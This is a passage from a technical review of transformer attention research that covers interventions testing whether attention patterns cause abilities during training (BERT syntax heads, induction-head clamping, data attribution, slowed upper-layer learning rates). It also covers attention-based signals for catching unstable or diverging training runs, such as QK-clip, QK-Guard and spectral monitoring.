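So far, this is checkpoint analysis. The order of events suggests that the attention pattern led to the grammatical ability, but something else could have caused both. The researchers therefore added a term to the loss for every pair of words i and j with a direct grammatical link:

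loss = normal loss + λ Σ γ(i, j)

γ(i, j) is the highest attention weight from i to j in any head plus the highest from j to i. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words and so suppresses the pattern, while a negative λ promotes it. The links came from a parser, a program that had analysed the training text beforehand. The results are averages over three seeds, with the added term left out of the loss:

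| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Pattern promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training prevented the sudden rise in grammatical ability. Between 100,000 and 300,000 steps, the suppressed models improved at predicting words but got worse on BLiMP, so slower training alone doesn't explain their poor grammar. They still did better than guessing, which means they had learned some grammar in another way.

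Promoting the pattern helped early in training but later led to the worst loss, and it did not improve BLiMP scores at 100,000 steps. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern competes with another useful strategy. When the pattern was suppressed, the loss began to fall at about step 6,000, earlier than in normal training, and the models relied less on nearby words and more on distant ones.

Because of this competition, the researchers tried suppressing the pattern only briefly. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the pattern formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower. The difference in BLiMP scores was not significant, and the advantage in loss had disappeared by 300,000 steps. The researchers had chosen 3,000 steps from several options because it gave the lowest loss at 100,000 steps, so some of the small gain may be due to chance.

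When the researchers stopped suppressing the pattern well after step 6,000, the usual jump in the parse score did not occur. This is better evidence about learning than suppression throughout training, because the models could use the pattern by then and still did not develop it normally. But they lost less quality than models in which suppression ended at around step 6,000, while the other strategy was forming. Chen and colleagues' description of the pattern as "necessary" for grammar therefore seems a little strong. The experiments show that the pattern normally contributes a lot to grammatical ability, and that a model without it learns less grammar.

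The penalty may also have had an unintended effect. It applies in every head to attention between grammatically linked words, which are often close together, so it also makes it harder to move information between neighbouring words. Penalising attention between equally close words that have no grammatical link would help to separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely related to the pattern. In their favour, grammatical ability always rose after the parse score did, even when they shifted the timing of the parse score's rise.

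### Leftovers and side effects

Chen and colleagues also compared 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Across these models, the attention parse score did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy or the loss. Someone with only the finished models might have concluded that the pattern is unrelated to grammar.

The suppression experiment suggests a different explanation. All the models had the pattern, and a model may need only a certain amount of it. In the runs that promoted the pattern, grammatical ability began to rise before the parse score levelled off, which also points to a threshold. If every model in a comparison is above the threshold, we can learn little about whether the pattern matters from differences in their parse scores.

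A pattern can also look more important than it is. Chen and colleagues describe two ways for this to happen:

- The pattern may be a **leftover** from early training, like the human tailbone in Saphra's comparison. Other parts of the network may have adapted to it, so that removing it still does damage.
- The pattern may be a **side effect** of training that never contributed to the ability. Chen and colleagues compare this to the human chin, which may have no function of its own.

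Ablating patterns in the finished model can't reliably identify leftovers or side effects. Removing a leftover may reduce performance even though a model trained without it would still have learned the task. Removing a side effect can also reduce performance if the ablation gives the rest of the network values unlike any it received in training.

In the image classifiers that Saphra mentioned, neurons that respond to a single class are an example of a leftover. According to Chen and colleagues, later research found that networks need these neurons only briefly, early in training. Suppressing BERT's grammar heads lowered its BLiMP score, which is evidence against their being a mere side effect. Whether they later become leftovers is less clear, because testing this would require suppressing them only late in training and giving the model time to adapt.

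### Holding parts of a network fixed

A more direct method is to fix part of a network's calculation at its ideal value from the first training step and let the model learn the rest. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) calls this clamping. The researchers used small transformers with two layers of eight heads and no feed-forward networks. The models did the character-labelling task from the later study of fading in-context learning, but the labels changed at random between inputs, so the models had to use the prompt.

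Several induction heads formed in the second layer. In the finished model, removing the strongest one reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other made almost no difference. Yet the model could reach 98% accuracy with only the strongest second-layer head switched on. Removing heads one at a time made each look nearly useless because the others could replace it.

The researchers then trained new models with only one second-layer head active from the start. Each learned the task almost perfectly, but more slowly than the model with eight. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but were not necessary for it.

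With clamping, they could also ask why the loss stays flat for so long and then drops. A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose a model predicts a × b × c, the right answer is 1, and all three numbers start at 0.1. With a squared-error loss, training increases a at a rate proportional to

(1 − abc) × bc

At the start, the gradient on a is about 0.01 in size. Fixing b and c at 1 raises it to 0.9, 90 times larger. When all three numbers are trained, each changes slowly while the others are small, so they stay on a plateau together and then rise quickly. With b and c fixed at 1, a approaches its target smoothly.

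In the real models, the researchers clamped different parts of the induction circuit:

| Part fixed from the start | How the model learned the rest |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Long plateau, then a sudden drop in the loss |
| Attention to the previous token in one first-layer head | Much the same |
| Everything the first layer contributes | Still a sudden drop, but it took less than half as long |
| Finding the matching character | Smoothly |
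| Copying the label | Short plateau, then a quick drop |
| The first layer and copying | Almost smoothly |

Supplying the previous-token pattern ready-made hardly changed the course of learning, even though the pattern is commonly used to track the formation of induction heads. The researchers concluded that the sudden drop comes from three interacting parts: passing on information about the previous token, matching the characters and copying the label. Earlier work had mostly overlooked copying. Matching took longer to learn with more types of character, and copying took longer with more labels. In ordinary training, both changes only delayed the drop.

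Singh and colleagues also compared clamping with a test on saved checkpoints, in which they gave each checkpoint from ordinary training a perfect matching pattern and measured the loss. Copying seemed to appear suddenly in this test. When they clamped the matching pattern throughout training, the model learned to copy smoothly. Copying had appeared suddenly in ordinary training because its progress depended on the other parts.

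The same limitation applies to the experiment in which Baherwani and colleagues patched attention patterns from later in training into an earlier checkpoint. It shows what the earlier model could do with better patterns, but not how the model would have developed with them from the start.

Clamping can give misleading results. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely, probably because some of these heads normally help with copying. When the researchers reused a finished first layer's parameters, learning was much faster if the layer came from a model with the same starting parameters than if it came from a model with different ones, even though both layers worked. They therefore fixed the values the network calculates instead of its parameters, which requires knowing the right values in advance. This is possible for an induction circuit in a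 toy task, where a run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, but much harder for most heads in a large language model.

### Changing the training data

Researchers can also influence a pattern through the training data, without changing the model's calculations. *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a 2026 study of which training samples produce induction heads, estimates how a head's score would change if one sample were weighted slightly more in training. The estimate compares the direction in which the sample pushes the head's parameters with the direction that would raise the score. Samples with a large effect were often highly repetitive, such as computer markup or meaningless strings of repeated characters.

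The researchers then retrained Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters through the period in which induction heads form. Ignoring up to 10% of the samples, chosen for their high influence, delayed the heads' formation, and repeating those samples sped it up. Doing the same with random samples had no such effect. The scores eventually reached similar levels either way, so the influential samples changed the speed of formation more than the outcome.

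In-context learning improved when induction heads formed faster and got worse when they formed more slowly. The researchers call this causal evidence that the heads support the ability, but acknowledge that other factors may be involved. Repetitive text could train several parts of a model to use earlier context, and removing it would then slow them all down. The experiment shows that the data affects both the heads and the ability, but not that the ability depends on the heads. Blocking the heads directly while keeping the data the same would test that better.

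### Slowing attention in the upper layers

An attention pattern can be harmful early in training and useful later. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a 20-layer language model with 270 million parameters. They suspected that heads in the upper layers start to focus on particular positions before the lower layers provide stable information. Because the gradient of softmax almost vanishes when attention is very sharp, an early mistake is hard to correct.

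They reduced the learning rate to a quarter of its normal value early in training, but only for the matrices that produce queries and keys in the upper half of the model. Over three pairs of runs, this lowered the final perplexity from 26.80 to 26.30. The modified models reached the normal models' final loss with 13% fewer tokens, and their average score on seven benchmarks was 0.4 percentage points higher. Halving the learning rate for the whole model raised perplexity to 31.42, so the benefit did not come from slower learning in general.

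The lower layers developed their copying patterns at the same time as before. In the upper layers, sharp attention appeared after 20% of training instead of 3%. The researchers also set the upper layers' queries and keys to zero, which makes their attention completely even, and measured how much perplexity rose:

| Point in training | Normal training | Upper layers slowed early |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 82.3 | 0.35 |
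| End | 146.1 | 17.4 |

The normal model's predictions depend heavily on the attention patterns in its upper layers. The modified model depends on them much less and predicts text slightly better. Analysing the normal model alone would therefore overstate how much good predictions depend on these patterns. How much a finished model depends on a pattern can be partly an accident of how it was trained.

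The practical benefit is probably small for many current models. In a Llama-style model of the same size, perplexity improved by only 0.02, mainly because a different type of feed-forward network, which multiplies two signals together, already keeps the upper layers from focusing too early. In a larger model of the original type, with 700 million parameters, perplexity improved by 0.13.

### Choosing when to intervene

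Even a detailed record of one training run shows only what happened when the pattern formed at a particular time. To find out whether the model needed the pattern to learn, researchers have to compare that run with others in which they prevented, delayed or supplied the pattern.

Watching a pattern form during training can help researchers decide when to intervene. In the BERT experiments, stopping the suppression after 3,000 steps helped slightly for a while, but stopping it at around step 6,000 produced the worst models of all. Chen and colleagues learned this by training models with many different stopping points and comparing them afterwards. Anyone planning a similar experiment on another model would first need to know roughly when the pattern forms, and checkpoints from an ordinary run can show this if they are close enough together. Clamping a component from the first step removes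 the need to choose a time, but does not show whether the model needs that component only at a certain stage.

Zhu and colleagues used live attention measurements to decide when the upper layers' learning rate should begin returning to normal. At each evaluation, the program measured the average attention that the lower layers gave to earlier occurrences of the same token. The return began once this average had been at least 0.005 three times in a row, but no earlier than 3% of the way through training and no later than 12%. But returning to the normal rate at a fixed point, after either 3% or 6% of training, kept most of the benefit. If a team has already trained a similar model, choosing the point from that run's checkpoints may work nearly as well as measuring attention live.

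## Using attention to catch failing training runs

Most findings about attention can wait until training is over, but a warning that a run is failing is useful only while someone can still rescue the run or stop paying for it. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from 2024, took 2.8 million GPU-hours, and Huang and colleagues put the rental cost at about $5.6 million. If attention patterns showed a problem thousands of steps before the loss did, live monitoring would easily save more than it cost.

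### Two ways for attention to break down

One kind of failure starts with attention logits that grow too large:

1. Training enlarges the matrices that produce queries and keys. A logit multiplies a query by a key, so if the entries of both matrices become 3 times larger, the logits become 9 times larger.
2. Softmax saturates, which means that one position takes nearly all the weight. In the four-token example, logits of 1, 0, 3 and 0 gave "sat" 0.81 of the weight. Logits of 9, 0, 27 and 0 give it 0.99999998.
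3. The head can hardly correct a mistake. The gradient of a weight w with respect to its own logit is w(1 − w), which in this example becomes ten million times smaller.
4. Small changes in the parameters can now have large effects. If two positions have logits of 1,000 and 995, the first takes over 99% of the weight, but a 1% change in either logit can give nearly all of it to the second. Later layers then receive quite different information, and the loss may jump.

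Low numerical precision makes this worse. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the representable values between 512 and 1,024 are 4 apart, so storing a logit of that size can change it by up to 2.

The other failure is **entropy collapse**, in which attention becomes so concentrated that its entropy is close to zero. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) named it in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* and linked it to the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss is hx²/2, where x is the only parameter and h is the curvature. Each training step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and h = 15, the factor is −0.5, and x approaches the minimum. With h = 25, the factor is −1.5, and x moves further from the minimum at every step. If concentrated attention raises the curvature too far, a learning rate that used to work makes training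 diverge.

Growing logits can cause entropy collapse, but the two don't always occur together. With 1,000 positions, a position whose logit is 12 higher than all the others gets 99.4% of the attention weight, so entropy can collapse while every logit is small. If all the logits are large but equal, entropy stays at its maximum. A program that records only logit size or only entropy can therefore miss a failure that the other would show.

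### Entropy and logits in 2023

Zhai and colleagues at Apple tracked attention entropy in transformers for images, speech, translation and language modelling. In one image model, the loss oscillated early in training just as entropy dipped sharply. When they doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to near zero and training diverged.

Researchers tested whether concentrated attention causes the instability by multiplying all the attention logits of an image model by ten during training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising to its peak, attention entropy fell to near zero, the curvature rose above the stability limit and the run became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, though with lower accuracy than an undisturbed run. The experiment shows that a sudden change in attention can ruin training, but it can't separate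 the effect of low entropy from that of large logits, because multiplying the logits produces both.

They also proved a lower limit on the entropy of a row with T positions:

H ≥ ln(1 + (T − 1)β) + σ√(T(T − 1)) β / (1 + (T − 1)β), where β = exp(−σ√(T / (T − 1)))

σ combines the size of the inputs and the size of the query-key product. For 256 positions, the lower limit on entropy is 4.1 nats when σ is 5, but only 0.12 when σ is 10 and 0.00001 when σ is 20. Entropy doesn't have to fall to this limit, but little prevents it from collapsing quickly once the matrices have grown.

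To prevent failed runs, Zhai and colleagues divided each parameter matrix by its largest singular value (the most it can stretch an input) and multiplied the result by a learned number. They tested eight combinations of training settings for an image model, and all eight worked with this design, whereas seven had diverged with the standard one.

Attention entropy has two problems as a warning sign of a failing run. Zhai and colleagues report that entropy collapse and training instability appear together, which leaves little time to act. Many healthy heads also have low entropy, including previous-token heads and heads that put most of their attention on a sink token. A gradual fall in a model's average entropy may only mean that its attention sinks are developing normally.

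Also in 2023, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the instabilities of large models in small ones by raising the learning rate, and used the maximum attention logit to predict when large models would become unstable, according to *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A team can do this kind of test before the expensive run begins.

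### Clipping in Kimi K2

The best-known large training run to use an attention measurement produced Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Its developers used Muon, an optimiser that helps a model learn more from each token than the usual alternatives do, but tends to make attention logits explode. In a medium-sized test run, the logits soon passed 1,000, according to a Chinese commentary on the K2 report, *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025).

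The remedy, QK-clip, uses a limit of 100. After each training step, the program takes the largest logit S that each head produced in that step and computes

factor = min(100 / S, 1)

It then multiplies the head's query and key matrices by the square root of this factor. If S is 144, the factor is 0.69 and both matrices shrink to 83% of their size, which would reduce the largest logit to 100. The attention pattern also becomes slightly softer. If two positions had logits 3 apart before scaling, the favoured one's share of the weight falls from 95% to 89%. Heads below the limit are unchanged. According to the notes in *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), another common remedy, which squeezes the logits into a fixed range just before softmax, was not enough because the underlying dot products could still grow.

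*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. In the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads exceeded the limit at least once. None did after that, so clipping stopped. The explosion in the test run makes it plausible that K2 would have failed without clipping, but one smooth run doesn't prove it.

This is live monitoring without a viewer: a program reads the measurement and corrects the head before the next step.

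### Prevention in 2026

Other developers have adopted the method. The driving system in *DriveZero* (2026) uses QK-clip with a limit of 1,000, and its loss spiked without clipping. Clipping doesn't prevent every failure, though. In *Musec* (2026), training a medium-sized GPT model with K2's optimiser, including the clipping, still diverged at the highest learning rate.

A common alternative to clipping is query-key normalisation, which rescales every query and key to a standard length before multiplying them. For vectors with 128 entries, this limits the logit to 11.3, but learned multipliers can raise it again. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) found that, in a 400-million-parameter model, the maximum logit hovered near the clipping limit with clipping and stayed lower with normalisation. But the multipliers can raise the logit a lot. In *DriveZero*, the maximum was 5,125 with normalisation and 995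 with clipping.

Huang and colleagues write that frontier developers monitor attention entropy and the maximum logit, but the sources they cite for this date from 2023 to 2025, so it is harder to say what developers monitor in the largest runs of 2026.

Once normalisation keeps the attention logits small, the remaining failures may have other causes. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, used this normalisation in all their runs to rule out attention as a cause. Some models still trained normally for a long time before the loss rose irreversibly. The output logits, the scores for each possible next token, had grown so large that rounding distorted them. In small models, computing the output layer in 32 bits prevented the failure. Monitoring attention would probably not have revealed the problem in time.

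The same experiments weaken the case for inspecting attention on strange training batches. When the researchers skipped the batches that triggered shorter spikes and restored the optimiser's earlier state, this only delayed the spikes. The model was already unstable, and another batch could trigger a spike.

### An alarm that turns on the remedy

In *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested QK-Guard on models with up to 350 million parameters. QK-Guard comes close to the complete monitoring system that Barez and colleagues could not find at scale.

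Xie and colleagues first reproduced a known failure in which a small GPT-2 model trains normally and then collapses. In their version, a FlashAttention-style program kept its running totals in 16 bits instead of the usual 32. All six runs with this fault collapsed between steps 700 and 1,400.

QK-Guard runs the model on four fixed texts every 50 to 200 steps. For each layer, it finds the largest logit in every row and averages these maxima. If the average in any layer exceeds 30, the program switches on query-key normalisation for the rest of training. The researchers chose this threshold using one model and did not change it afterwards.

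In a model with a different way of encoding positions, the average crossed 30 at step 6,150, when the loss was still normal at 3.47 and at least 1,500 steps before the collapse. In six more pairs of runs, every run without the guard again collapsed and no guarded run did. The alarm also worked when the fault came from rounding the gradients of all the parameters, including those outside attention.

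Clipping the queries and keys when the alarm went off also saved the runs, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70, but two obvious responses did not. Cutting the learning rate tenfold left the final loss at 6.65. Returning to an earlier checkpoint, reshuffling the data and resetting the optimiser also failed, at least from the two restore points the researchers tried, which gave losses of 8.86 and 9.40. Both restore points came after the trouble had started, and the faulty arithmetic was still in place.

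The alarm once went off in a run that had no fault. A false alarm probably does little harm when the response is to switch on normalisation, which many models use from the start. But a team willing to use normalisation throughout doesn't need to monitor logits to know when to switch it on, which limits the alarm's value. In the original GPT-2 tests, models with normalisation from the first step ended within 0.03 nats of the guarded ones.

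### Watching changes to the query-key product

Huang and colleagues ruled out reading logits from fused kernels in a large run and instead look for signs of faulty arithmetic in the parameters.

Rounding errors in low-precision attention can have a consistent bias. Suppose each training step adds a biased error of size 1 in one direction and random errors of size 10 in many others. The biased error grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random errors grow in proportion to the square root of that number. After 100 steps they are about the same size. After 10,000 steps, the biased error is 10,000 and the random errors are about 1,000. Recent changes to the parameters should therefore concentrate in a few directions as the fault builds up.

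Attention logits depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so the researchers track how the product changes over 500 steps:

ΔF = W_q(t) W_k(t)ᵀ − W_q(t − 500) W_k(t − 500)ᵀ

The singular values of this matrix, s₁, s₂ and so on, show how large the change is in each of its main directions. The researchers convert them into an effective number of directions:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = sᵢ² / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

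This is calculated the same way as the effective number of positions in an attention pattern. Four equal singular values give 4 directions. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, the result is 1.2.

They tested this on a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active per token. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. To imitate faulty arithmetic, they cut off binary digits in two of the quantities that attention uses to compute gradients. The most severe fault left only the leading digit, and the milder ones left one or two more.

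With the most severe fault, D had fallen about 13% below that of a healthy run by step 15,000. The loss and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) were still falling, and accuracy on a language test was still improving. The loss began to rise only around step 19,000, so monitoring the spectrum would have given about 4,000 steps of warning. The effective number of directions in the parameters themselves was still 97% of the healthy value, because everything the model had accumulated since the start of training masked the recent changes.

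For the milder faults, the product showed more than the query and key matrices did when the researchers analysed their changes directly. This table gives the shortfall from the healthy run at step 35,000, using a close approximation of ΔF that leaves out the product of the two matrices' changes:

| Digits left | Query and key changes | Product changes | Loss begins to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16.6% | 25.8% | Step 36,000 |
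| Two | 3.5% | 9.9% | No rise reported |

It would also be hard to set an alarm based on these numbers. A shortfall of about 13% appeared 4,000 steps before one run failed, but a shortfall of 9.9% appeared in a run with no reported failure. A 5% threshold would have raised a false alarm in the second run, unless that run was going to fail later.

The signal helped locate the fault. At step 15,000, the entropy of the router's choices was within 0.6% of its healthy value, which suggested that the fault was in attention rather than the router. When the researchers changed how strongly training balances the load between experts, the router's entropy changed by about 16%, but the attention measure changed by less than 2%.

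The computing time is reasonable. The product for one head is a large matrix, but it has few independent directions, so its singular values can come from a much smaller matrix. Huang and colleagues timed both methods on one Huawei accelerator:

| Matrix width | Full matrix | Smaller matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 ms | 3.8 ms |
| 1,000 | 166 ms | 3.4 ms |
| 2,000 | 1,513 ms | 30 ms |
| 4,000 | 3,603 ms | 124 ms |

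If every head took as long as the matrix in the last row, a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 heads would need about two minutes on one accelerator, compared with an hour by the full method. The calculation uses only parameters from checkpoints 500 steps apart and no text, so a separate machine could do it while the run continues.

The main obstacle is the need for a healthy run to compare against. Huang and colleagues measure each shortfall against an otherwise identical run without the fault, because healthy changes can also concentrate in few directions. Nobody trains a second frontier model just for comparison. A team could instead look for a sustained fall in the value during a single run, since the healthy value rose and then levelled off. But the researchers did not test such a rule, and a change in the data or the learning rate might also cause a fall.

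Qiu and colleagues raise the same objection to more familiar signals. In one of their models, a largest singular value of 7.5 was normal, while in another, about 2.5 preceded a failure. They propose a measure with a natural zero point, which shows whether each input to a layer points with or against the direction the layer amplifies most. In healthy layers, inputs pointed both ways and the average stayed near zero. In a failing attention layer, the average had dropped below −0.2 by step 6,671, before the loss exploded around step 11,000. But the researchers had picked that layer after seeing its largest singular value grow abnormally around step 8,000. Someone watching live at step 6,671 would have had to check every layer, and might have found harmless ones that looked similar.

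### A test on 23 loss spikes

In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) compared attention with much simpler warning signals. They trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. They defined a spike as the loss rising at least tenfold above its recent level or becoming infinite, and counted a warning if it came in the 500 updates before the spike.

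They set the threshold for each signal on one group of runs, allowing at most two false alarms per 10,000 updates, and tested it on 16 others with 23 spikes:

| Signal | Spikes with a warning | False alarms per 10,000 updates | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughness of the loss | 23 | 2.44 | 0.960 |
| Minimum loss | 23 | 2.34 | 0.946 |
| Minimum gradient norm | 22 | 2.34 | 0.917 |
| Lowest attention entropy of any head | 15 | 1.59 | 0.911 |
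| Maximum attention logit | 4 | 1.70 | 0.645 |

AUROC is the chance that a signal looks more alarming just before a spike than at another time, so random guessing gives 0.5. The maximum attention logit ranked last of the 21 signals tested. Although entropy gave only 15 warnings, its AUROC is close to the gradient norm's and it raised fewer false alarms.

Roughness is the typical change in the logarithm of the loss from one update to the next, divided by its overall variation in the last 500 updates. The warning came when this ratio was low, which meant the loss was drifting unusually smoothly. Calculating roughness takes almost no computation and requires no access to the model.

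The ranking probably doesn't carry over directly to large language models, for three reasons. The first is the cause of the spikes. Karlov and Kravatskiy say earlier work found that spikes of this type occur when the final layer's parameters stop growing after a rapid increase. If so, it isn't surprising that attention logits gave little warning. They gave a clear warning in Xie and colleagues' runs, where the runaway was in the queries and keys.

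The data also differ. The small transformers trained on the same few thousand sums hundreds of times, and their loss could fall close to zero. A language model sees new text at every step, and some batches are harder than others. The resulting noise could easily hide a slow, smooth drift. A tenfold rise in loss would also be a strange standard for a spike in a language model. The collapses that Xie and colleagues studied took the loss from around 3.5 to around 10, which wouldn't count as a spike by that standard.

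False alarms are the third problem. At 2.44 per 10,000 updates, a run of 1.25 million updates would have about 300. That might be tolerable if each alarm only sends a message to an engineer, but not if it stops the run.

Still, the result is a good reason to compare any attention alarm with the loss curve, which every team already records. Huang and colleagues show that the loss was still falling when their spectrum had changed, but they did not test whether the roughness of the loss curve had changed too.

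### A 70-billion-parameter run without attention monitoring

*K2-V2* (K2 Team, 2025) describes an open 70-billion-parameter model from a university in Abu Dhabi. The model, which is unrelated to Kimi K2, was trained with FlashAttention on 12 trillion tokens. The paper's account of the run's stability focuses on loss spikes, gradient norms and parameter norms, and does not mention attention entropy or logits.

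An automatic detector was triggered when the lowest loss in a sliding window of recent steps was above one threshold and the highest was above another. With thresholds of 2.5 and 4, for example, a loss that ranged from 3 to 5 throughout the window would trigger it, but a single jump from 2 to 6 would not, because the window would still contain normal values. A sensitive version sent engineers a message. A stricter one automatically restarted the run from the latest checkpoint, as it did for a severe spike around step 464,000.

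The team let narrow spikes pass because they often went away on their own. It rolled training back after wide ones, which sometimes damaged the model's performance on other tasks. Most spikes came in the first 40% of training.

This detector reacts only after the loss has risen, but that may be early enough. If checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, a rollback would lose about 500 steps on average, plus the time needed to detect the spike. Those 500 steps are about 0.04% of the 1.25-million-step run, so predicting an ordinary spike in advance would save very little.

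An early warning is much more useful when damage builds up for longer than the gap between checkpoints. In the severe fault that Huang and colleagues describe, the parameter changes were already abnormal 4,000 steps before the loss rose, so the latest checkpoint would have contained the damage. Nobody has shown how often this happens in real runs. K2 Team has released K2-V2's training history, so researchers may be able to find out by measuring attention at the checkpoints before the worst spikes and checking whether it changed before the loss did.
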